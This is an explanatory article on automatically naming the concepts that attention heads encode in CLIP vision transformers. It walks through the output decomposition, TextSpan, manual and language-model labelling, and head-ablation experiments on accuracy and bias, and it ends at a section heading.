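# Automatically identifying the concepts that attention heads encode in vision transformers

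## How a vision transformer's output splits into attention heads

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small patches and turns them, layer by layer, into one list of numbers that summarises the image. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each collecting information from the patches and adding it to the summary. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) reports that some heads specialise, including one whose output varies mainly with colour, one that tracks the number of objects, and one that tracks geographic location.

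Identifying the concepts in attention heads means working out such roles and giving each head a short name. In the 2023 procedure, an algorithm attached a list of text phrases to each head, and a person then read the lists and wrote down what each head seemed to do. This manual step scales badly because a single model can have hundreds of heads, so later methods use a language model for it or replace it with a measurement. Both the old and new methods rely on the fact that the summary at the end of the network is a sum in which each head contributes one term.

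### From patches to a single vector

A neural network represents everything as vectors (lists of numbers). Most of its steps multiply a vector by a matrix of weights, which are learned during training and then stay fixed. The transformer is a neural network design that came from language processing. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images with as few changes as they could in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*.

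The model treats an image as a sequence of vectors called tokens. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a weight matrix to produce one vector per patch, then adds a position vector that encodes the patch's location. The sequence also includes a class token, which corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image, bringing the total to 257 tokens. The class token's value after the last layer represents the whole image.

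Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. For example, to update the class token, a head gives every token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and takes a weighted sum of the tokens' contents. The feed-forward block transforms each token separately. Each block adds its result to the token's existing vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

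The "Large" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers, and 16 heads per layer, for a total of 384 heads. ViT-L/14 is the Large model with 14-pixel patches. ViT-B and ViT-H are the smaller "Base" and larger "Huge" models. Researchers usually count layers from zero, so L22H11 is head 11 in the second-to-last layer of ViT-L/14.

### A space that images share with text

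A vision transformer alone produces vectors that people can't interpret. Most work on naming heads therefore uses CLIP, a model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder, often a vision transformer, and a text encoder, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training adjusts the weights on large batches of pairs so that each image vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths.

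A CLIP model can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", the model encodes the resulting sentences, and the predicted class is the one whose text vector is closest to the image vector. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes.

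CLIP maps the image encoder's output into the shared space with a single matrix multiplication. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding the results, so if the encoder's output is a sum, each term can be mapped into the shared space separately.

### The output as a sum of contributions

And the encoder's output is a sum. The class token starts with some value. The attention block of the first layer adds a vector to it, the feed-forward block adds another, and so on through the last layer. Write $P$ for the projection matrix into the shared space, $z_0^0$ for the starting value of the class token, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ for what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $l$ add to it. Then the representation of an image $I$ is

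$$M(I) = P z_0^0 + \sum_{l} P a^l + \sum_{l} P m^l .$$

The attention terms split further. The usual description of an attention layer joins the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut the large matrix into blocks, one per head, and get exactly the same answer by multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding. The heads of a layer are thus independent and additive, even though computer code rarely treats them so. For head $h$ in layer $l$ the contribution is

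$$c^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h} \, P \, W_{VO}^{l,h} \, z_i^{l-1} .$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is token $i$ as it arrives from the layer before, with $i=0$ for the class token and $i=1$ to $N$ for the patches. The number $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that the head gives to that token. $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the value-output matrix, which fixes what the head takes from a token and what it adds to the class token as a result. The two ingredients do separate jobs. Attention weights determine where the information comes from and change with every image, whereas the value-output matrix determines what kind of information the head moves and never changes after training. (Methods that split this matrix into singular vectors, its separate input and output directions, exploit exactly that.)

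The vector $c^{l,h}$ is the head's direct contribution. ViT-L/14 has 384 of these vectors, plus 24 from the feed-forward blocks and one from the initial class token, and all 409 add up to the image representation. The decomposition itemises a computation after it has run, and the attention weights and feed-forward outputs still depend on the image in complicated ways.

One can also group the same terms by patch, or by both patch and head. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to draw heatmaps. In one example, the patches that pushed a geolocation head towards "Photo taken in Paris, France" were those covering the Eiffel Tower.

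The only complication is layer normalisation, which subtracts from a vector the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the entries by learned amounts. Transformers apply it to the input of every block, but the outputs still add up, with the tokens $z_i$ in the formula replaced by normalised tokens. Many CLIP models also apply it just before the projection, where the standard deviation is that of the whole sum. Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the network and record this mean and standard deviation. With both values fixed, normalisation consists of a multiplication, which they fold into $P$, and an offset, which they divide equally among the attention terms. The equal division is a convention, since any other division would give the same total.

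### A class score, head by head

Each contribution lies in the shared space, so one can take its dot product with the vector of any phrase. Gandelsman and colleagues interpret the result as the similarity between the head's output and that phrase. A class score then splits into one score per head.

As a simplified example, suppose the shared space has two dimensions and the model has three heads. The text vector for "zebra" is (0.6, 0.8), and the vector for "horse" is (1, 0). For one photograph, the heads contribute as follows.

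| Head | Contribution | Score for "zebra" | Score for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | (0.5, 2.0) | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Shape | (2.0, 0.5) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Background | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | (3.0, 2.0) | 3.4 | 3.0 |

In the table, the shape head scores "horse" higher, but the texture head scores "zebra" higher by a larger margin, so the model outputs "zebra". Cosine similarity would also divide both totals by the length of the image vector, but that length is the same for every class, so dividing by it cannot change which class scores highest.

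The arithmetic is exact, but its interpretation is less certain because CLIP's training compared only the whole sum with a caption, never the output of a single head. The assumption that a head's contribution has the same meaning as the nearest phrase is plausible but needs testing.

### Which heads matter

Describing all 384 heads would be wasteful if most of them added very little to the final sum. The standard way to check is mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) apply it to single heads because it removes what a head contributes about the particular image but keeps the head's average effect. Setting the output to zero would remove both.

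In the zebra example, suppose that the texture head contributes (0.5, 0.5) on average. Replacing (0.5, 2.0) with this average lowers the head's score for "zebra" from 1.9 to 0.7 and leaves its score for "horse" at 0.5. The totals become 2.2 for "zebra" and 3.0 for "horse", so the model's answer changes to "horse". A head that contributed the same vector to every image could be ablated without changing any answer.

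Gandelsman and colleagues ran this test on three models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They first replaced the direct contributions of all the feed-forward blocks at once with their averages over the ImageNet validation set.

The feed-forward ablation lowered ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12%. The loss was 1.65 points in ViT-H/14, which started at 77.95%, and 3.18 points in ViT-B/16, which started at 70.22%. Ablating the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first, hardly changed accuracy until the last four layers, where it dropped sharply. Another test combined the feed-forward ablation with ablating the part of each head's output that comes from the class token attending to itself. This still left ViT-L/14 at 73.87%, so almost everything that reaches the final sum directly and helps with classification is information that heads have drawn from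 the patches. Because of these results, the analysis covers only the last four attention layers, which in ViT-L/14 are layers 20 to 23 and contain 64 heads.

The result concerns whole layers, but individual heads within a CLIP model can help or hurt performance. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports ablating each of the 144 heads in a 12-layer CLIP model in turn and measuring how well the model matched images with texts in a retrieval task. Some ablations improved performance, raising mean recall by up to 1.2%.

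The concentration in late layers does not hold for every vision transformer. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) ablated the layers of six models, starting with the last and moving backwards. CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions or labels, lost all their ImageNet accuracy after a few layers were ablated. Models trained on ImageNet declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of their layers were ablated. One of them, MaxViT, lost little accuracy when its last four layers were ablated. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that these models store useful features redundantly across layers. The training data seems to matter more than the training method, since DINO, which was trained on ImageNet without labels, also declined gradually, like the models trained with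 labels. Searching only the last four layers of such models could miss a good deal. These models also lack a text encoder, so the researchers had to train linear maps from each contribution into CLIP's space to compare it with text.

### What the direct contribution leaves out

The decomposition and the ablations based on it measure only direct effects. When Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the feed-forward blocks, they changed those blocks' terms in the final sum but not what the blocks had already passed to later heads. Influence through later layers is an indirect effect. An early layer may detect edges or stripes that every later head depends on and still add almost nothing to the sum.

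There is good evidence that feed-forward blocks contribute to the output through later attention heads. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied a 12-layer CLIP model and traced what each neuron, a single unit of a feed-forward block, adds to the final representation through later heads. They called this the neuron's second-order effect. Ablating these effects for all the neurons in a layer hurt performance most in layers 8 to 10, which are just before and among the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Ablating them in layer 9 lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Feed-forward blocks therefore supply much of the information that the late heads pass on, even though they look dispensable when one counts only direct contributions.

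Measuring a component's overall effect can understate its importance. When the same authors replaced the activations of the layer 9 neurons with their averages and let the rest of the network run, accuracy fell only to 52.3%, although this intervention blocks more routes to the output. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the missing part. Direct contributions avoid this problem because they exclude any response from later layers.

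The limitation also applies to the late heads. A head in layer 20 of ViT-L/14 adds its vector to the final sum, but the heads in the next three layers also take that vector as part of their input. A name derived from the head's direct contribution describes only what it adds to the sum. For heads in layer 23, such a name leaves out much less, because only one feed-forward block comes after them.

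## Describing a head with text and naming it by hand

A dot product compares a head's output on one image with one phrase, but naming a head takes phrases that fit its behaviour over many images. For each head, Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm, TextSpan, returns a ranked list of phrases that track how the head's output changes from one image to the next. Picking the phrases with the highest average similarity would work poorly, because a head may add nearly the same vector to every image. Some phrase will match that vector well, even though the vector carries no information about any particular image.

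### How TextSpan picks its phrases

Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to a head's outputs it would give useful directions, but they would come without words. TextSpan searches only among directions that belong to phrases. Let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be a head's direct contributions on $K$ images and $\bar{c}$ their average. The variance that a set of phrases $T$ explains is

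$$V(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_T (c_k - \bar{c}) \right\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_T$ keeps only the part of a vector that one can build by scaling and adding the text vectors of the phrases in $T$. The goal is the set of $m$ phrases that explains the most variance. No formula gives the best set, and a pool of 3,498 phrases contains more than $10^{130}$ different sets of 60, so nobody can try them all. TextSpan is greedy and picks one phrase at a time:

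1. Run the images through the model and record the head's direct contribution to each.
2. Encode every candidate phrase with CLIP's text encoder, and project each text vector onto the space that the head's outputs span. This discards whatever part of a phrase's meaning the head could never express.
3. Take the dot product of each phrase with every output, and compute the variance of these scores across the images.
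4. Add the phrase with the largest variance to the list.
5. Remove the direction of that phrase from all outputs and from all phrases. For a vector $v$ and a chosen phrase vector $r$, this means replacing $v$ with $v - \frac{\langle v, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\, r$.
6. Go back to step 3 until the list has $m$ phrases.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) places TextSpan in the matching pursuit family, a group of greedy algorithms from signal processing that rebuild a signal from a few entries of a fixed dictionary. Within that family, TextSpan is most similar to simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, which chooses one set of entries for many signals at once. In TextSpan, the signals are a head's outputs on all the images, and the dictionary is the pool of phrases.

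### A worked example

Suppose a head produces the outputs (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) on four images, and the pool contains three phrases.

| Phrase | Vector | Variance, round one | Vector after removing "red" | Variance, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "winter" | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| "scarlet scarf" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.46 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |

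The scores of "red" on the four images are 2, −2, 0 and 0. They average zero, so their variance is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. The scores of "scarlet scarf" are 1.6, −1.6, 0.6 and −0.6, with a variance of 1.46. The algorithm picks "red" in the first round because its variance is higher. "Red" accounts for 2 of the total variance of 2.5, or 80%.

TextSpan then removes the red direction. The first two outputs become (0, 0), and the other two don't change. "Scarlet scarf" shrinks to (0, 0.6), which points the same way as "winter", so either phrase would now explain all the remaining variance. But TextSpan doesn't rescale the shortened phrases to a common length, and the variance of the scores grows with the square of the length. The variance is 0.5 for "winter" and 0.18 for "scarlet scarf", so TextSpan picks "winter". A phrase that mostly repeats an earlier choice is left with little length, so TextSpan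 tends to pick one that is mainly about something new, which is usually what one wants.

The example also shows two ways to misread such lists. First, the variance ignores signs, so a high rank for "red" means the head's output varies along a red axis, including away from red on some images. Second, each phrase after the first describes only what the earlier phrases left over. If the pool had lacked "winter", the list would have been "red, scarlet scarf". A person would probably conclude that the head is about red things, although the second direction contains no red.

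### Where the phrases come from

TextSpan can only pick phrases that somebody put into the pool. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, general image descriptions with one characteristic each, and gave it examples such as "Warm indoor scene". They reviewed the results, then manually prompted it for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The final pool has 3,498 sentences.

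Extending the pool by hand makes practical sense, because a colour head can get a list full of colours only if the pool contains enough of them. It also introduced some human judgement before the algorithm ran. Heads for colours and letters have cleaner lists partly because the researchers added colours and letters to the pool. A head for a property that nobody thought to add, such as the angle of a shadow, was less likely to get a clean list.

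For comparison, the same authors built three other pools: the 3,498 most common English words, 3,498 random vectors not derived from text, and 28,767 sentences. They got the sentences by asking ChatGPT for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class without letting it use the class name. With few phrases per head, this larger pool preserved more of the model's accuracy than the general one, but with 60 the two did about equally well.

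### How much of the model survives

A list of phrases could be easy to read but miss most of what a head does. To test for this, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contribution of each head in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 with its projection onto the chosen phrases, which discards everything the phrases can't express. They also mean-ablated the direct contributions of the earlier attention layers and of all the feed-forward blocks. With 60 phrases per head, the model still classified 72.77% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Some of this small drop is not due to the phrases, since ablating the feed-forward blocks alone lowers accuracy by 1.13 points.

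This result is less impressive than it looks, though, because a head's outputs can vary in only about 64 directions. Each head in ViT-L/14 reduces a token to 64 numbers (1,024 divided among 16 heads) before writing to the full-length vector. Almost any 60 sufficiently different phrases would cover most of those directions, whatever the phrases mean. The comparison between pools is better evidence. Gandelsman and colleagues tried lists of 10 to 60 entries, in steps of 10, and at every length the ChatGPT sentences kept more accuracy than the common words or the random vectors. The sentences therefore fit the heads' outputs better than arbitrary directions do, but this doesn't establish whether one word can sum up a head's list.

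### From a list to a label

Some lists are easy to label. The table shows descriptions from the top five for each of six heads in ViT-L/14. Gandelsman and colleagues labeled the first three. The other three lists have no obvious common theme.

| Head | Some of its top five descriptions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| L22H11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" | Colours |
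| L23H10 | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 10", "The number fifteen" | Counting |
| L22H8 | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter D" | Letters |
| L20H5 | "Urban nostalgia", "A photo with the letter K", "Serendipitous discovery" | None |
| L21H4 | "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge", "Dramatic skies" | None |
| L22H9 | "A photo of food", "Hands in an embrace", "Futuristic technology display" | None |

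TextSpan produces the middle column. Once someone has fixed the pool, the images and the length of the list, it needs no further human judgement to choose descriptions, so anyone who reruns it on the same model should get the same phrases. A person writes the last column. As *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out, TextSpan connects heads to descriptions but does not assign concept labels to them. Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists and decided what each head was for. They relied on those decisions when they ablated heads to make CLIP less dependent on backgrounds in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images with land or water backgrounds.

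Naming even the clear heads takes some interpretation. The list for L23H10 includes both groups of people and pictures of numerals. The name "counting" suggests that the head responds to how many things an image contains, whereas "numbers" would cover printed digits as well. For L20H4, the top five descriptions include "Image with five subjects", "Image with a trio of friends" and "A photo of an adult", which support calling it either a counting head or a people head.

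Gandelsman and colleagues also retrieved the ImageNet images on which a head's output was most similar to each of its top descriptions. They did this for selected heads and for three heads drawn at random, and in most cases the images matched the text. This supports the individual descriptions, but it doesn't settle which label covers all of a head's descriptions, because pictures of six people would turn up for both a counting head and a people head.

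### Where the manual step fails

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, object that summarising the lists takes extensive manual effort and often leads to no firm conclusion. The mixed lists above show the second problem, and they are common enough to matter. Other lists are only partly clear. L22H7 has the four seasons in its top five, followed by "Posed shot". L23H11 begins with two letters of the alphabet and continues with "Serendipitous discovery", "A fin" and "Unusual angle". A reader must decide whether to ignore the stray phrases, but the published lists don't show how much variance each phrase explains. In the worked example, "red" explained four times as much as "winter", but a bare list would have put them on consecutive lines, as if they were nearly equal.

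Naming heads by hand takes more effort as the number of heads grows. The top five descriptions for the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 come to 320 phrases, which a patient person can read in an afternoon. The full lists of 60 come to 3,840. The work also starts again with every new model, because training gives heads their roles in no fixed order. Knowing the number of a colour head in one model doesn't help to find one in another. This would be tolerable for one carefully studied network, but it is a serious obstacle to comparing a dozen models.

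A more basic difficulty is that different concepts can produce similar lists of descriptions. Yeo and colleagues looked for the heads that lead CLIP to confuse birds with their backgrounds in Waterbirds by comparing the contributions of heads on correctly and wrongly classified images. In ViT-B/16, this method picked out two heads with scenic descriptions. The list for L11H6 includes "Photo taken in Namib Desert" and "contemplative coastal view", and the list for L10H10 includes "Peaceful rural farmland" and "Serene garden pond". Anyone reading these lists would label both heads "places".

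Yeo and colleagues conclude that L11H6 encodes the background itself, while L10H10 encodes the association between a background and a class of bird. As evidence, they had the model classify the background instead of the bird, and found that ablating the background heads lowered accuracy much more than ablating the association heads did. The difference matters for correcting the bias because ablating a background head also destroys the model's ability to recognise backgrounds. The heads' text descriptions can't reveal this difference, because they list the phrases a head's output resembles but not how the model uses that output.

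The same authors warn that evaluators may disagree about a list of descriptions. They don't measure how often this happens, but their paper contains a good example. They write that the TextSpan descriptions of their background heads fully match the intended concept. Yet the top five descriptions for the background head in ViT-H/14, L28H11, include "A bamboo", "A picture of a baby" and "Blurred boundaries". A reader who didn't know which concept the other method had assigned to this head would be unlikely to come up with "background".

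Prior knowledge seems to have shaped the labels in another study too. In *Domain Adaptation of Attention Heads for Zero-shot Anomaly Detection*, Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP to find defects in industrial products and medical images. Training gave each head a weight that strengthens or weakens its output. They then used TextSpan's word lists to explain why training had amplified some heads and suppressed others. They took the word "inspection" as a sign of features related to inspection when it appeared next to "mesh", "hat" and "football" among the amplified heads of layer 8, but dismissed it as noise among the suppressed heads of layers 18 and 19 because the words around it were irrelevant.

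One amplified list, from layer 18, includes "dog", "ship", "lake", "thailand" and "tennis" along with "workshop" and "assembly". Jeong and colleagues interpret it as industrial context and measurement. Some of the mixing arises because they merge the descriptions of several heads into one list per layer, and the lists for single heads might be more coherent. But the interpretations follow the weights so closely that a reader who didn't know the weights seems unlikely to have reached them.

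Their lists also show how much a label can depend on the pool. For the amplified heads in layers 16, 17 and 19, the descriptions are mostly whole phrases like "Close-up of textured synthetic fur", while for the suppressed heads in the same layers they are single words such as "guitar" and "washington". The descriptions for the two groups apparently came from different pools. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the late amplified heads specialise in fine textures and surface patterns. They may be right, but a pool of common English words has few ways to describe the texture of synthetic fur, so the suppressed heads could hardly have got the same label even if they encoded something similar.

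### Three explanations for unclear heads

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that not every head captures a single image property, and they consider three possible explanations. The first is that some heads don't correspond to any coherent property. CLIP's training doesn't require a head to have a function that people have a word for. A head without a coherent property should get no label, but TextSpan can't return that result because it keeps adding phrases until the list reaches the length the user chose.

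The second possible explanation is that the head tracks a coherent property for which the pool has no description. In the worked example, if "red" is removed from the pool and the head stays the same, "scarlet scarf" wins the first round with a variance of 1.46, and "winter" comes second. The list wrongly suggests a head for winter clothing, although 80% of the variance in the head's output lies along the red direction.

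The mistake wouldn't show up in the reconstruction test either. The two remaining phrases span the whole two-dimensional space, so projecting the outputs onto them changes nothing, and the model's accuracy would stay the same. The same thing can happen in real heads, which have many more dimensions, whenever the list is long enough to cover most of the output space. A larger pool makes gaps less likely but requires generating and checking more phrases, and no pool size can rule gaps out.

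The third explanation is that several heads may work together, and only their combined outputs have a coherent role. Each head's list would then show a fragment of that role, and a better pool or a more careful reader would not help. A person cannot tell from a mixed list alone which of the three explanations applies, though each calls for a different response: leaving the head unnamed, adding phrases to the pool, or analysing the head together with others.

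## Having a language model name the heads

The most direct way to replace the person who reads the lists is to give each list to a language model and ask what the descriptions have in common. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied this method to six CLIP models. *Pruning the Paradox*, by Madasu, Lal and Howard, added a score for how well the descriptions fit the resulting label. A check like this is necessary because a language model will label almost any list, even one without a theme.

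### From five labels to 320

The six models are an OpenAI version and an OpenCLIP version each of ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Each OpenCLIP version was trained on a public dataset, either DataComp or LAION-2B. Madasu and colleagues run TextSpan on the last four layers of each model, which have 48 heads in each ViT-B and 64 in each ViT-L, or 320 across all six models. They keep the top five descriptions for each head.

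They then label five heads by hand and put the lists and labels for those heads into a prompt as examples. Given this prompt and the list for another head, ChatGPT returns a label, usually a single word such as "Colors" or "Locations". This is in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

### The Concept Consistency Score

Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) act as judges. For each of a head's descriptions $T_1, \dots, T_5$, each judge decides independently whether the description fits the head's label $C_h$. The Concept Consistency Score is the number of descriptions that all three accept:

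$$\mathrm{CCS}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{all three judges accept } T_i \text{ as fitting } C_h\right] .$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a description that two judges accept and one rejects adds nothing to the score. Madasu and colleagues call a score of 5 high, 3 moderate, and 0 or 1 low, but give no label to scores of 2 and 4.

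The table shows two heads from the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B.

| Head | Label | Descriptions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L23H5 | Nature | "Intertwined tree branches", "Flowing water bodies", "A meadow", "A smoky plume", "Blossoming springtime blooms" | 5 |
| L21H6 | Professions | "Photo taken in the Italian pizzerias", "thrilling motorsport race", "Urban street fashion", "An image of a Animal Trainer", "A leg" | 0 or 1 |

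For L23H5, all three judges accepted even the one doubtful description, the smoky plume, which could rise from a factory chimney. For L21H6, only the animal trainer clearly names a profession. ChatGPT may have reasoned that pizzerias employ cooks and races employ drivers, but at least four descriptions were each rejected by at least one judge. A low score can mean that the list has no theme or that ChatGPT missed the theme. The first seems more likely for this list, which includes both a leg and street fashion.

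Across the six models, 79 of the 320 heads have a score of 5. The share ranges from 17% in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 33% in the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. These shares only roughly fit Madasu and colleagues' conclusion that larger models and richer training data produce more consistent heads, since the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B has a larger share (27%) than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 (25%). That same ViT-B/16 had the worst (highest) "entanglement score" of the six models in the 2024 paper, so which models count as interpretable depends a good deal on the measure.

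### Judges that agree, and labels that fit everything

To check the judges, one of the authors went through 100 descriptions from three of the models and decided whether each fitted its label. Agreement with the language models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.81 and 0.83. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} ,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If both sides accepted half of the descriptions, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean that they agreed on 91%.

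This agreement is high, but a single annotator who helped design the score is a weak standard of comparison. The check also covers only the judges' task of deciding whether a description fits a given label, which is much easier than deciding whether that label is the best one for the head.

A label can fit all five descriptions just by being very broad. Of the 79 heads with a perfect score, ten are labeled "Descriptive" or "Descriptions", and three are labeled "Visual". TextSpan picks from a pool of image descriptions, so these labels would fit nearly any list it could produce. Head L20H4 in ViT-L/14, whose list could suggest either people or counting, got the label "Subjects" and a score of 5. That label covers both readings, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

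Two of the clearest heads that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled by hand, L22H11 for colours and L23H10 for counting, are missing from the list of perfect scores for ViT-L/14. They are also missing from the lists for scores of 3, 1 and 0, so each must have scored 2 or 4. A single description that doesn't fit the label lowers the score, so a vague label that fits every description can score higher than a specific one.

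Seventeen of the 36 low-scoring heads have labels such as "Diverse", "Varied" or "Variety". ChatGPT probably used these words when it found no common property, and the low scores are a correct warning about those heads.

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey methods that use one language model to describe the parts of another. They note that the descriptions are often too generic and change with the wording of the prompt and the model that writes them. A different labeller could therefore give the same CLIP head a different label, which would change its score.

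### Removing the high-scoring heads

If the score identifies heads that matter, removing high-scoring heads should damage the model more than removing others. Madasu and colleagues tested this by setting the attention weights of the chosen heads to zero, a method they call soft pruning. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and the number of heads in each group.

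| Model | High heads | Low heads | Intact | Without high heads | Without low heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 8 | 4 | 65.08% | 56.07% | 62.39% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 11 | 8 | 54.95% | 53.14% | 53.72% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 10 | 4 | 68.22% | 51.70% | 65.38% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 13 | 6 | 76.92% | 65.55% | 72.51% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 16 | 11 | 78.28% | 75.66% | 77.55% |
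| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 21 | 3 | 83.37% | 80.07% | 83.25% |

Removing the high-scoring heads lowered accuracy more than removing the low-scoring ones in all six models. The loss was larger on some harder datasets. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell from 49.85% to 25.49% without its high-scoring heads and to 47.27% without its low-scoring ones. The pattern also held for finding videos that match a text.

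This pattern didn't hold everywhere. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, removing the low-scoring heads did more damage than removing the high-scoring ones in three of the six models, though not always by much. The accuracy of the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B dropped from 82.82% to 78.91% without its 13 high-scoring heads, but to 75.38% without six low-scoring ones. On Oxford-Pets, both ViT-L/14 models improved a little whichever group was removed.

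The groups in the table also differ in size, and removing more heads should do more damage regardless of their scores. In the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, the CIFAR-100 loss is only slightly larger per high-scoring head (0.87 points) than per low-scoring head (0.74). To control for group size, Madasu and colleagues removed as many heads as in the high-scoring group, chosen at random from the other heads, and averaged the results of five draws. The random removals caused only minor losses, and the gap between random and high-scoring heads was narrower in the larger models. The version of *Pruning the Paradox* published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 adds a comparison with equal numbers of high- and low-scoring heads on three datasets. Removing the high-scoring heads again did substantially more damage.

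These controls make it unlikely that the number of heads explains the result, but depth could still explain part of it. In the four Base models, 20 of the 42 high-scoring heads are in the last layer, which has a quarter of the heads examined. Late layers contribute most to the final sum, so removing a set with many last-layer heads would probably do more damage whatever their descriptions. A control set with as many heads from each layer as the high-scoring set would show whether depth matters here. Unlike mean ablation, setting a head to zero also removes its average output, so some of the loss may be unrelated to what the head encodes about particular images.

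A more specific experiment gives better support for the labels themselves. Country-211 tests whether a model can identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in. When Madasu and colleagues removed the high-scoring location heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. The differences were much smaller for general object recognition. In a ViT-B/32, removing the object heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.58 points, compared with 0.58 for the location heads and 0.38 for the colour heads. Unlike "location", which names something the model needs for one kind of task, "objects" is so broad that it's hard to predict which task removing those heads should affect most.

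### High-scoring heads and social bias

The heads that help most with accuracy also seem to contribute to social bias, which is the paradox in the title. To measure bias, Madasu and colleagues gave the models neutral prompts for 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist", and ranked images of people by how well they matched each prompt. They computed MaxSkew, which measures how strongly the most over-represented group dominates the top of the ranking. Lower values mean less bias.

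On FairFace, a dataset of face photographs, removing the high-scoring heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered MaxSkew from 64.61 to 55.55 for race and from 40.19 to 38.21 for gender. Most of the other changes were smaller. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, MaxSkew for gender fell only from 41.24 to 41.11. In its ViT-L/14, MaxSkew for race rose from 59.28 to 59.75, although the paper describes the reduction as consistent across all models. On SocialCounterfactuals, a set of images that vary the race and gender of the people shown, MaxSkew for gender in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 4.05 to 1.22.

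The published bias results don't prove Madasu and colleagues' claim that high-scoring heads learn spurious correlations that amplify bias, because the results include no comparison with random or low-scoring heads. That comparison is especially important here because damaging a model can reduce skew by itself. A model that ranked faces at random would show almost no skew. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had the largest reduction in skew for race on FairFace and also lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-100.

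However, general damage probably isn't the whole explanation. In the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, MaxSkew for race fell from 61.92 to 55.59, while accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by only 3.3 points. Some high-scoring heads plausibly carry information about race or gender that affects the ranking, but we can't tell which ones from removing all 21 at once.

### How often a language model sees a pattern that isn't there

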